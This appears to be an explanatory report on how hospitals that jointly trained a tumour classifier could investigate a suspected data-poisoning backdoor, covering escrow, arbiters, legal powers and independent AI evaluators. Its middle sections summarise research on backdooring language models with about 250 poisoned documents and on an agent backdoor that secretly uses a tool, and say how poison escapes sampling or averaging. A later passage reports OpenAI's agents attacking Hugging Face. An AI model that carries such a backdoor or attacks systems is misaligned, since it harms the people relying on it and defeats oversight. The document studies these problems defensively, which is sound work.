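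The hospitals probably have some time before this power reaches them. Article 74 has applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But the access to training data concerns only high-risk systems, and Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone the main rules for them. As Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out, the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which include the rules that define "high-risk". European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

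- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I

A tumour classifier would normally count as a medical device, which puts it under Annex I, so Article 74 seems unlikely to give anyone access to the hospitals' scans before August 2028. Until then, a regulator would have to rely on medical-device law or a court order. A model released before that date may never come under the high-risk rules, because the Act exempts many systems already in use unless their design changes significantly.

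When the power does apply, the authority would normally be the one that already supervises medical devices. The hospitals should agree in advance that the trustees will honour its valid requests and offer it the same stages of access as the arbiter. Since the Act limits access to what the authority needs, the hospitals can reasonably propose that it look at the fingerprints before the scans. But the authority doesn't have to follow this sequence, and it may need to see far more than 1,000 scans. The trustees' programs would then need a separate procedure for exceeding the monthly limit.

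Courts can also order people to hand over what they control, so a court could demand a hospital's own archive without opening the deposit. To read the deposit, it would need the encrypted scans from the escrow agent and the cooperation of three of the five trustees. If all five are in one country, a single court could compel enough of them. If they are spread across at least three countries, with no more than two in any one, the court would need help from abroad.

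Spreading the trustees out achieves little if the hospitals can instruct them, because a court could order the hospitals to give those instructions. The contract should let only the arbiter, or an authority with a valid legal demand, request an opening. The hospitals should also remove a clause in Escrow London's template that lets an escrow agent facing a lawsuit leave the deposit with a court clerk. The clerk couldn't read the encrypted scans, but the agent could no longer ensure that every copy is deleted on time.

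The trustees should log a court-ordered opening in the same way as any other. If the court forbids them from telling the hospitals, the trustees can ask the court for permission to log a sealed entry that becomes readable when the ban ends.

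## How the arbiter examines the data

After a complaint passes the contract's test, the arbiter has to find perhaps 250 marked scans among a million, expose as few patients as possible, and reach a finding that the losing hospital can check for itself. Much of this work happens before anyone sees a scan.

### Fixing the evidence and the question

The arbiter first preserves the evidence. It saves the latest log root with the witnesses' signatures and records the hash of the model that misread the scans. It tells the escrow agent to stop deleting data, so that Hospital C can't remove its poisoned scans with fake withdrawal requests. The cloud company and the clinics must keep their copies of the model, because the hospitals could replace the faulty model with an update. The arbiter also logs a hash of the complaint so that the clinic can't change its account later.

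Next, the arbiter varies the square's size, brightness and position to find out exactly what triggers the fault. The contract's test has already shown that the square changes the model's answer, but the arbiter needs a more precise description to search the data. Suppose the model calls tumours healthy whenever a bright square 6 to 12 pixels wide is near a corner, but reads the scans correctly when the square is dimmer or near the centre. The arbiter can then search for bright squares of that size near corners, and is less likely to mistake an ordinary scanner mark for the attacker's.

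Before requesting any scans, the arbiter writes down what would make a scan suspicious, how many suspicious scans would support a finding against a hospital, and what would clear the hospital. It logs a commitment to this plan. An arbiter that set the criteria after seeing the scans could find something odd in any hospital's archive.

### Why random sampling is weak

If a pool of *N* records contains *k* poisoned ones, a random sample of *n* records includes at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. If 250 of 10 million records are poisoned, an arbiter who samples 10,000 has a 22% chance (1 − 0.999^250) of drawing at least one poisoned record.

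There is good evidence for the figure of 250 in language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained a chosen phrase followed by gibberish. Training on 250 of these documents made models of every size write gibberish after seeing the phrase, while 100 were too few. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data.

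Producing gibberish is a simple task, so other backdoors may need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly use a software tool. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. It often took hold with about 1,000 or more. If 1,000 of 10 million records were poisoned, the sample of 10,000 would include at least one of them 63% of the time.

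Both studies confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, so a larger pool means more work for the arbiter but not for the attacker. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned records, the arbiter must open about 1.2% of the pool, whatever its size. That is 11,900 scans for the hospitals and 119,000 records for a pool of 10 million.

The sample clause in the hospitals' contract lets the arbiter open 1,000 scans without further approval. If the arbiter picked them at random from the million, the chance of including a poisoned scan would again be 22%. A single marked scan would also prove little, since the mark could be accidental.

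Souly and colleagues also found that an attacker who packs poison densely into each training step needs more of it. This makes it harder for the attacker to concentrate the poison in so few steps that random replays of the training miss it.

### Letting the fault guide the search

The arbiter can use the misread scans to guide its search instead of sampling the training data at random. It can find the training scans that the model treats most like the misread ones, using fingerprints like CalTrain's or gradients like UTrace's, and open the closest matches first.

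The arbiter can also combine the scores of individual scans into one score per hospital, but a simple average would hide the attack. Suppose ordinary scans score 0.1 on average and Hospital C's 250 poisoned scans score 0.9. Hospital C's average over 200,000 scans would be 0.101, too close to the other hospitals' 0.1 to notice. Rose and colleagues therefore count only the most relevant records from each contributor. If the arbiter averaged only each hospital's 250 highest scores, Hospital C would stand out.

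An older method, Camel, makes the model approximately forget one contributor's data and checks whether the error goes away. Rose and colleagues show that this can fail when two contributors supply the same poison, because forgetting one copy leaves the other in place. Similarity scores can flag both contributors in that case.

A high score does not prove guilt, because scans mislabelled by mistake can score as high as poisoned ones. The arbiter should therefore use scores only to choose which scans to open.

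The scores also show which batches the matches come from. If 230 of the 500 closest matches are in three batches that Hospital C submitted on one afternoon, the arbiter can later ask the reviewer for permission to open those batches in full. It first requests the 500 matches, plus 100 random scans from each hospital. Because this request goes into the log, the arbiter can't use the case to browse other patients' scans.

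### Where to look

The arbiter can examine the data in one of three places.

| Place | What people see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A secure room | The scans themselves | People can remember or photograph what they see, and whoever runs the room can interfere |
| Approved queries in an enclave | Only the answers | The program finds only what someone thought to ask for |
| Joint computation by several parties | Only the result | It is very slow for large datasets |

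### What happened when OpenAI hosted an inspection

The best-known inspection of hidden training data took place in a secure room. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles, and the Daily News and seven sister papers sued later. To find out which articles OpenAI had used, the publishers needed to search data that only OpenAI held.

The *Stipulation and Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) sets out the procedure both sides agreed on. The inspectors worked at OpenAI's offices or another place it chose, on a secured laptop connected to a computer that held the data. They had to give five days' notice of each visit and seven days' notice of any software they wanted to use, and OpenAI could refuse the software on reasonable grounds. They could not bring phones or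 cameras. Their notes could include statistics, such as the number of matches, but no copied training data. To get a printout, they had to give the exact file and line numbers, and OpenAI had seven business days to provide it or object.

The same court's *Stipulation and Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) applied almost identical rules to Microsoft's data, again at a place Microsoft chose. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) in a lawsuit against Anthropic also provides for a secured computer. Courts can go further, as in a California case described in Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), where the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over one complete dataset under a confidential security plan.

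In a joint letter to the court dated 1 November 2024, The New York Times and Daily News complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the New York inspection. They had spent 27 person-days searching and found millions of their works, but said they were nowhere near done. They wanted OpenAI to state which works it had used. OpenAI replied in the same letter that the publishers' consultants had overloaded the system with badly formed searches. It said it had built a powerful machine to search several hundred terabytes of text and had installed hundreds of tools at the publishers' request. The Times had by then spent at least $7.6 million on the whole lawsuit, according to Tobitt (2024), in *‘Millions’ of NYT and NY Daily News stories taken by OpenAI*.

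Two weeks later, on 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines, according to the publishers' letter to the court, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The publishers said they had "no reason to believe" that it was deliberate. TechCrunch's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* reports that OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure, and eWeek reports that the publishers had to redo the work.

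OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* gives a different account. It says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's set-up, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using to store its results. According to OpenAI, no actual data was lost and the Times only had to repeat its searches.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million records of its models' outputs and postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. The publishers asked for sanctions again in July. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes their claim that OpenAI spent two years hiding its ability to search the training data and output logs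 for their articles. They say this came out when the court made an OpenAI witness testify a second time. Outsiders can't easily judge the claim because the public version of the testimony is largely redacted, according to The New York Times (2026), which is a party to the case. The publishers also accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence, as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

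The main question, whether the training was legal, is now before the trial judge. In September the parties asked him to decide it without a trial, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Hendrix also reports that the judge accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works.

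The arrangement was poor even if OpenAI acted honestly throughout, because the company under inspection chose the room, built the machines, approved the tools and stored the inspectors' results. When something went wrong, the publishers had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own system or go back to court. In the hospital case, neither the contributors nor the cloud company should host the inspection. The arbiter should use its own machines, copy its results to a second machine every evening and log a hash of them. It can practise on dummy scans to find missing tools and overloaded disks before any dispute arises.

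Several of the New York rules are still worth copying, especially the ban on cameras, the signed list of visitors and the limits on notes. But they are better suited to inspecting 1,000 scans than several hundred terabytes of data.

### Asking questions inside an enclave

The arbiter could instead send a program to the data. For example, the program could search all million scans and count how many from each hospital are labelled healthy and have a bright square in a corner. The reviewer would read the source code first, and the trustees would release the data keys only to an enclave whose attestation showed that it was running that exact program.

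Suppose the counts are 0 for Hospital A, 1 for B, 250 for C, 3,400 for D and 0 for E. The arbiter now knows that the square is common in the data from C and D, though nobody has seen a scan. Somebody has to look at a few scans to learn that Hospital D's squares come from a screening unit's scanner and that those patients really were healthy. The program would also miss a second backdoor with a different pattern.

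Counts can also be used to identify patients. If one query counts all of Hospital C's healthy scans and another counts all except those of women born on a certain date, the difference between the counts may describe a single person. The enclave should not report counts for small groups, and the arbiter should log every query. A search of the whole deposit would exceed the limit of 5,000 data keys a month, so the trustees' programs would need a separate rule for keys that go only to an approved enclave.

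### Arc, an audit in which nobody sees the data

In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold shares of the data, much as the trustees hold shares of a key. They compute on the shares and reveal only the result. This avoids relying on a chip, but the computers still need a way to check that they received the right data. Arc, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, solves this problem.

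Because participants can change their data before an audit, even a trusted auditor would have to watch the whole training run and every prediction. Arc links the stages with receipts instead:

1. **Training.** Each hospital commits to its data. The computers check the data against the commitments, train the model, commit to the model and sign all the commitments together. Each hospital checks that its own commitment is there and signs as well.
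2. **Prediction.** A clinic that submits a scan gets the answer and a longer receipt, which adds commitments to the scan and the answer. The computers and the model's owner sign it.
3. **Audit.** The clinic submits the receipt, the scan and the answer. The model's owner supplies the model, and the hospitals supply their data again, all in shares. The computers check the signatures and compare every input with its commitment before they run the agreed analysis.

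The receipt would have helped the radiologist because it proves that the hospitals' model gave those three answers. A rival could not get an audit of a prediction the model never made.

A guilty hospital might try to stop the audit by sending bad data or disconnecting. In many protocols, this ends the computation without showing who was responsible, so the hospital could block every audit without penalty. Arc's audits have identifiable abort, so if someone makes the computation fail, the honest computers can identify at least one cheater. Because identifying cheaters is slow, Arc first runs a faster version without this property and runs the slower version only if the first attempt fails. The commitments guarantee that both attempts use the same data.

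Arc's speed comes from how it compares data with commitments. It treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose Hospital C's data are the numbers 3, 5 and 2, so the polynomial is g(z) = 3z + 5z² + 2z³, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. Hospital C commits to g before training. At the audit, the computers pick a random number, say 4, and calculate g(4) from the shares they have received:

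12 + 80 + 128 = 220, which leaves a remainder of 16

Hospital C must then prove that the polynomial it committed to has the same value at 4. If it had changed its last number from 2 to 1, the computers would get 12 + 80 + 64 = 156, which leaves a remainder of 3, and the proof would fail. Two different polynomials can agree at a few points, but real systems choose from so many numbers that picking one of those points by chance is practically impossible. Hospital C also adds a random number to the result, so the value reveals nothing about its data.

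Lycklama and colleagues report that this method is up to 10^4 times faster and up to 10^6 times more compact than two other ways of doing the same check. One recalculates a standard hash, SHA3-256, on the shares. The other uses Pedersen commitments, which need a separate commitment for every number in the data.

In a test with a language model of 85 million weights, Arc's checks added 11 minutes to training and hashing added 1.1 days. Pedersen commitments would have added 16 weeks, about 15,000 times as long as Arc. Arc also needs less storage than Pedersen commitments, but more than hashing. For an image classifier with 3.9 million weights, each prediction would take 5 gigabytes with Pedersen commitments, compared with 720 bytes for Arc and 608 for hashing.

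The computation is slow, even though the checks that protect it take little time. Training the image classifier took 15 hours in the fastest setting, with three computers on a local network that all followed the rules. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the hospitals have roughly 3,000 times as much data, so a full audit of their model this way looks impractical for now.

Arc also needs every contributor to supply its data again, so if Hospital C refuses, the audit can identify Hospital C but can't examine its scans. The trustees could fill this gap by supplying the deposited scans, provided that the hospitals had logged Arc's kind of commitment alongside the salted hashes before training. Arc traces an error to a contributor using the forgetting method that two colluding hospitals can defeat. UTrace, which Lycklama also co-wrote, exposed that weakness.

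The best choice for the hospitals is to search in an enclave and then look at a few hundred scans in a secure room that the arbiter runs. If the hospitals stopped trusting the enclave's chip, joint computation would make sense for a small calculation.

### Checking and reading the scans

The trustees unlock the 1,000 scans. Before reading a scan, the arbiter checks it against its log entry and confirms that its batch is in the signed training report. A scan that fails either check may be evidence against the escrow agent or the cloud company, but it is not evidence against the hospital. The log check also stops a corrupt arbiter from planting a marked scan, because the planted scan would not match Hospital C's commitment.

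Two radiologists then read the scans separately, without knowing which hospital supplied them or which are the close matches. This keeps them from finding fault with a hospital because they already suspect it. They note any squares and say whether they see a tumour.

Suppose the arbiter finds that 236 of the 500 close matches come from Hospital C and have a square, an obvious tumour and the label "healthy". Among the 500 random scans, squares appear only on scans from Hospital D, and those scans are labelled correctly. The random scans show what is normal at each hospital. If none of the 100 from Hospital A has a square, probably fewer than 3% of all that hospital's scans do. The random scans are not meant to find poison, since 100 from Hospital C would include a poisoned one only about 12% of the time.

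The arbiter also searches for near-identical copies from different hospitals. If Hospitals B and C both submitted the same marked scan, the poison may have come from a supplier they share, such as a company that labels images.

Finding the marked scans does not quite prove that they caused the fault, so the enclave can test this by retraining the model twice, once without the 236 marked scans and once without 236 ordinary scans from Hospital C. If the fault disappears only in the first run, the marked scans are very likely the cause. The arbiter should remove the suspicious scans from all hospitals together, because leaving one hospital's copies in could preserve the backdoor. Each run takes as much computation as the original training, so the test is worthwhile only if the evidence already points to a hospital.

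### Hearing the accused hospital

Before the arbiter reports anything, it shows Hospital C the scans in question, with their salts and positions in the log. Hospital C should see only its own scans. It can repeat the hash checks and compare the scans with its archive. It may have an explanation that the arbiter missed, such as a faulty scanner or a labelling error by a contractor. It can also ask for another analysis, and if the arbiter refuses, the report must give the reason.

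If everything matches, the evidence supports only the conclusion that someone with Hospital C's signing key submitted exactly these scans and that the enclave trained the model on them. Even that conclusion assumes the chip's signature is genuine. With the retraining test, the arbiter can add that the scans caused the fault.

The scans don't show intent. The same 236 files could result if management ordered the attack, an employee acted alone, or an intruder altered the batch before Hospital C signed it. If the archive has older, clean versions of the same scans, someone added the squares between the archive and the upload. That narrows down where the tampering happened, but finding out who did it would take access records and interviews, which are not in the deposit.

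If the arbiter finds no marked scans, that does not fully clear the hospitals. The attacker may have used poisoned scans that look normal to a radiologist, or the operator may have forged the training report and planted the backdoor in the code.

### What goes into the report

The arbiter reports to the clinics whether the fault is real, which model has it, what the pattern looks like and whether training data caused it, so that they can check old scans for missed tumours. The arbiter should describe the pattern only after the clinics have stopped using the model, because until then someone could use the description to hide a tumour.

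The hospitals and any regulator entitled to it receive a longer version. It names the contributor, lists the suspicious scans by their positions in the log, and gives the number of scans the arbiter opened from each hospital. It also includes the analysis plan, the program code, the radiologists' disagreements and Hospital C's reply. No version contains scans, salts or patient details.

The arbiter should claim only what the evidence supports. It can defend a finding that Hospital C's batches contained the scans that caused the fault, but not a finding that Hospital C attacked the model.

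When the contract's 30 days end, the arbiter deletes the scans, the salts and the data keys, because someone with the keys could decrypt the data again without a log entry. To make stray copies less likely, the arbiter should keep the keys only on the machine in the secure room and wipe that machine in front of a witness. If Hospital C appeals later, the reviewer can ask the trustees to unlock the same scans from the deposit, which is logged as a separate opening.

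## Who can serve as arbiter

Hospital C will probably dispute any finding against it, so the hospitals need an arbiter whose decision even the loser has to respect. They should choose one before training, when nobody knows who will lose.

### Six tests for a candidate

The arbiter should have no stake in the outcome. A company that sells image labelling to Hospital C has a stake, as does a regulator that approved the model. The arbiter also needs enough skill in machine-learning forensics to reproduce the fault, trace it through fingerprints or gradients, and tell a poisoned scan from a carelessly labelled one. A good lawyer or radiologist can do only part of this work.

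The arbiter must be able to keep secrets, since it will hold opened scans for weeks. It also needs authority that the parties must accept, or the losing hospital will ignore its ruling.

The arbiter's liability for errors is harder to set. If a careless error costs Hospital D €5 million and the arbiter can lose only its €50,000 fee, Hospital D bears nearly all the loss. But unlimited liability would deter competent candidates or tempt the arbiter to call every case inconclusive. The hospitals can require the arbiter to carry liability insurance and include the premium in its fee.

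Finally, the hospitals and the clinics should share the arbiter's fee. If only the five hospitals paid, even in equal shares, the arbiter might depend on them for work and may favour the finding they all prefer, "cause not established". The clinics should pay their part through their licences and have a say in choosing the arbiter. Everyone should pay in advance, and the fee should be the same whatever the arbiter finds.

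### Why one organisation should not do everything

Different parties should store the deposit, hold the key shares, decide whether a trigger has occurred, and judge the data. An organisation that stored the deposit and held three key shares could read every scan in secret. If the trustees also decided on triggers, they could declare an incident whenever they wanted to open something. An escrow agent that judged the data would have to investigate itself if scans were missing.

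A less obvious conflict arises when the same arbiter decides whether the trigger has been met and then judges the data. An arbiter who has insisted on opening patients' scans will look foolish if they contain nothing suspicious, and so has a reason to find something. Under the sample clause, the arbiter decides on the trigger alone if no hospital objects. It would be safer for the reviewer to confirm every trigger by repeating the test. If the arbiter and the reviewer each have a 2% chance of being corruptible, independently of each other, the chance that both are is 0.04%.

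### How the candidates compare

These ratings are rough judgements for the hospitals' case.

| Candidate | No stake | Skill | Secrecy | Authority | Liability | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial escrow agent | Fair | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Arbitral tribunal with a technical expert | Strong | Fair | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Court-appointed expert or special master | Strong | Fair | Fair | Strong at home | Weak | Strong |
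| Regulator or government AI institute | Fair | Fair | Fair | Strong at home | Weak | Strong |
| Non-profit evaluator | Fair | Strong | Fair | Weak | Set by contract | Fair |
| Panel chosen by the contributors | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair | Set by contract | Weak |
| Software | Strong | Fixed questions only | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |

**Escrow agents** know how to store secrets, but they don't specialize in judging training data, and a liability cap like Escrow London's would leave a wrongly accused hospital with very little compensation. These companies should store the deposit but not act as arbiter.

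**Arbitral tribunals** are private courts whose decisions the parties agree in advance to obey. Many countries have copied into their own law the Model Law of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission. It lets a tribunal appoint an expert, and the parties may question that expert at a hearing and call their own. The New York Convention of 1958 obliges courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign awards, with few grounds for refusal, so Hospital C could not avoid paying by keeping its money abroad. However, an award binds only those who agreed to arbitrate, so the cloud company, the escrow agent and the clinics would all have to sign the agreement.

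Arbitrators are hard to hold liable. In England, section 29 of the Arbitration Act 1996 protects them unless they act in bad faith. An expert who decides a technical question under an ordinary contract has no such immunity, but the New York Convention does not cover the expert's decision. The hospitals can get both an expert they can hold liable and an enforceable award by hiring an insured expert to examine the data and having a tribunal turn the finding into an award.

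**Courts** can appoint experts too. Under Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, each party may question the court's expert before trial and cross-examine them at trial. A judge can also appoint a special master under Rule 53 of the civil procedure rules to run part of a case, such as a data inspection. The master must have no ties that would disqualify a judge, unless the parties accept those ties after disclosure. If a party objects to the master's factual findings, the judge decides the point afresh unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The court can divide the fee among the parties. But somebody has to sue first, and the clinics need an answer within weeks. A court appointment is a good fallback if the contract breaks down.

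**Regulators** have public money and stronger legal powers than any contract could give. Some government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, also have the technical skill. That institute took part in the study in which researchers poisoned language models with 250 documents. But a regulator may have to defend its own approval of the model, and a foreign hospital may suspect it of favouring local hospitals. Staff at Hospital D may also say less to an official who can fine their employer. Someone else should therefore serve as arbiter and send the report to the regulator.

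**A panel chosen by the contributors** works badly if each hospital names one member, because each member may feel loyal to the hospital that chose them. Instead, an outside institution can compile a list of candidates. Each hospital crosses off one name, as does a representative of the clinics, and a public random draw picks three of the rest. Suppose one candidate is secretly loyal to Hospital C and the others cross off names without knowing this. That candidate's chance of reaching the panel is 3 in 8 if the list has nine names and 3 in 20 if it has 21. Once on the panel, they would have only one of the three votes.

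**Software**, running in an enclave or as a joint computation, can run fixed checks, such as whether a scan matches its commitment, whether a batch was in the training run, or how many scans from each hospital have a bright square. Nobody can bribe the program, and the parties can read its code. But somebody has to write that code, and the hospitals must agree who pays if a bug leads to a false accusation. A program also can't judge a hospital's explanation for suspicious scans.

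### What AI companies allow outside evaluators

Non-profit evaluators have the most relevant recent record. METR, which assesses risks from advanced AI models, has worked under several sets of terms. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions.

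Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was getting employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions.

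Even narrow redactions can remove a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later without most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic on the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The new terms therefore protected METR's right to disagree, but readers could not check much of its evidence.

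OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one six-week project:

- OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends.
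- OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce may report which ones it refused.
- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full, unredacted findings.

Apollo Research has a six-person team and four months to assess OpenAI. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports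 that if employees outside an approved list approach the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope of the assignment. Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had treated it as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). The hospitals can avoid a similar argument by defining the arbiter's access in the contract and letting the reviewer settle disputes about it.

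### Would a non-profit evaluator pass the tests?

METR has relevant technical skill. It reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Tracing poisoned scans is different work, so the hospitals should test any evaluator on a practice model with a known backdoor.

METR has a good but imperfect record on secrecy. Its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with codenames for the most sensitive projects. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but counts both incidents as near misses.

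It is difficult to find an arbiter that is independent of AI companies, financially and otherwise. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR would probably fail the independence test for an accountant, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

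The social ties would matter little in a dispute between hospitals, unless the cloud company also developed AI models. Revocable access is the more serious objection, but the hospitals can resolve it by having the arbiter get its data from the trustees under a contract that no single hospital can cancel.

Commercial ties can also develop later. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The hospitals could similarly bar the arbiter from working for any party for two years after a case.

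When a reviewer judges between rivals, redactions and delays can also harm one of them. If OpenAI removes evidence from a report about itself, the public learns less about OpenAI, but a Hospital C that could redact a report on itself and Hospital D might remove the evidence that clears Hospital D. Only the reviewer should decide whether a hospital's trade secrets justify withholding anything beyond patient details.

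Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. In the hospital case, the clinics need their warning at once, and only the contributor's name can be withheld until the contributor replies.

METR has some experience of handling several competitors' secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But METR did not have to decide which of the four had harmed the others. In the hospital case, four contributors benefit if the arbiter blames the fifth, so the accused hospital must have a right of reply. A non-profit evaluator would make a good examining expert for a tribunal but could not replace the tribunal itself.

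### Finding causes without assigning blame

Air-crash investigators also need help from people who may be at fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent similar ones. Under its regulations, investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing parties and do not determine anyone's liability. Federal law keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts admit some of the investigators' factual material. Airlines and manufacturers can lend engineers to an investigation but cannot send lawyers or insurers, and the Board alone decides the probable cause.

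This separation would help if the fault came from a mistake. The technician at Hospital D who mislabelled scans is more likely to explain what happened if the explanation can't cost the hospital millions. The separation is less suited to an attack. The NTSB, for example, hands the lead to the FBI if the US Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, concludes that a crash may have been an intentional crime.

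One arbiter can't fully handle both finding the cause and deciding liability. Staff will not speak freely to someone who will later set the damages, and an arbiter who has already named a cause will find it hard to hear the liability case with an open mind. But the two questions overlap, because tracing the fault to Hospital C's batches also implicates Hospital C.

The hospitals can divide the work between the examining expert, who determines what caused the fault and which batches it came from, and a separate tribunal, which decides whether Hospital C broke the contract and what it owes. The tribunal may use the log and the opened scans, which anyone can recheck, but not what employees told the expert in confidence. This promise of confidentiality binds only those who sign the contract, so the expert should tell employees that a prosecutor could still demand the interview notes.

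METR called for something similar in AI after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. They would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read complete records and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

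METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the attack. A critic responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised their work but objected that their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The NTSB does not depend on goodwill because it can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. An AI investigation board would need the same power, public funding, and a law that protects what witnesses tell it.

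Such a board would also need more than one contact inside a company, because a contact could be dismissed, whether or not the dismissal was related to the investigation. NPR reports that OpenAI later fired three safety employees, one of whom had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators investigating the attack.

### When the contributors share no court

If organisations in two rival states train a model together, neither side would accept the other's courts or regulator, and both may distrust chips made in the other's territory. Arbitration might still work for private companies, but a government can stop a company from complying with the arbitrator's award.

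In the 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues for zero-knowledge proofs of training, the trainer commits in advance to the data, the starting weights and the model's design. Rival states could lodge such commitments with an independent governing body that neither controls:

1. Before training, each contributor lodges its commitments, and the body signs the log root.
2. During training, the operator lodges hashes of the intermediate results.
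3. If either state later reports a backdoor, the body selects training steps at random and asks for proofs that they used the committed data.
4. The body reports whether the proofs are valid, without seeing any data.

Nobody has built the proof system yet, and a valid proof would not show whether the committed data was poisoned. The arbitrating body would still need escrowed data that it could open, stored in a third country.

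The states could divide seven key shares so that each holds two and neutral trustees hold three, and any four shares would open the deposit. One state could open it only with help from two neutral trustees or from its rival, and could not block an opening alone because the other five shares would be enough. A state might refuse to join on those terms. Raising the threshold to six shares would give each state a veto, but a guilty state would surely use it, so the body should at least have the right to publish a state's refusal to open the deposit.

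A state whose contributor is under suspicion should not write the findings, even if a neutral laboratory examines the evidence. For example, Iran led the investigation after its armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, because the crash had happened on its territory. France's accident investigators read the flight recorders in Paris, but Canada and Ukraine still rejected Iran's final report as inadequate.

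Assigning blame is also the part of an investigation that states resist most. In 2014, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sent a fact-finding mission to Syria to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not to identify who. A joint body with the United Nations named culprits until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The next year, the organisation's members created a new team to identify those responsible, over Russia's objections.

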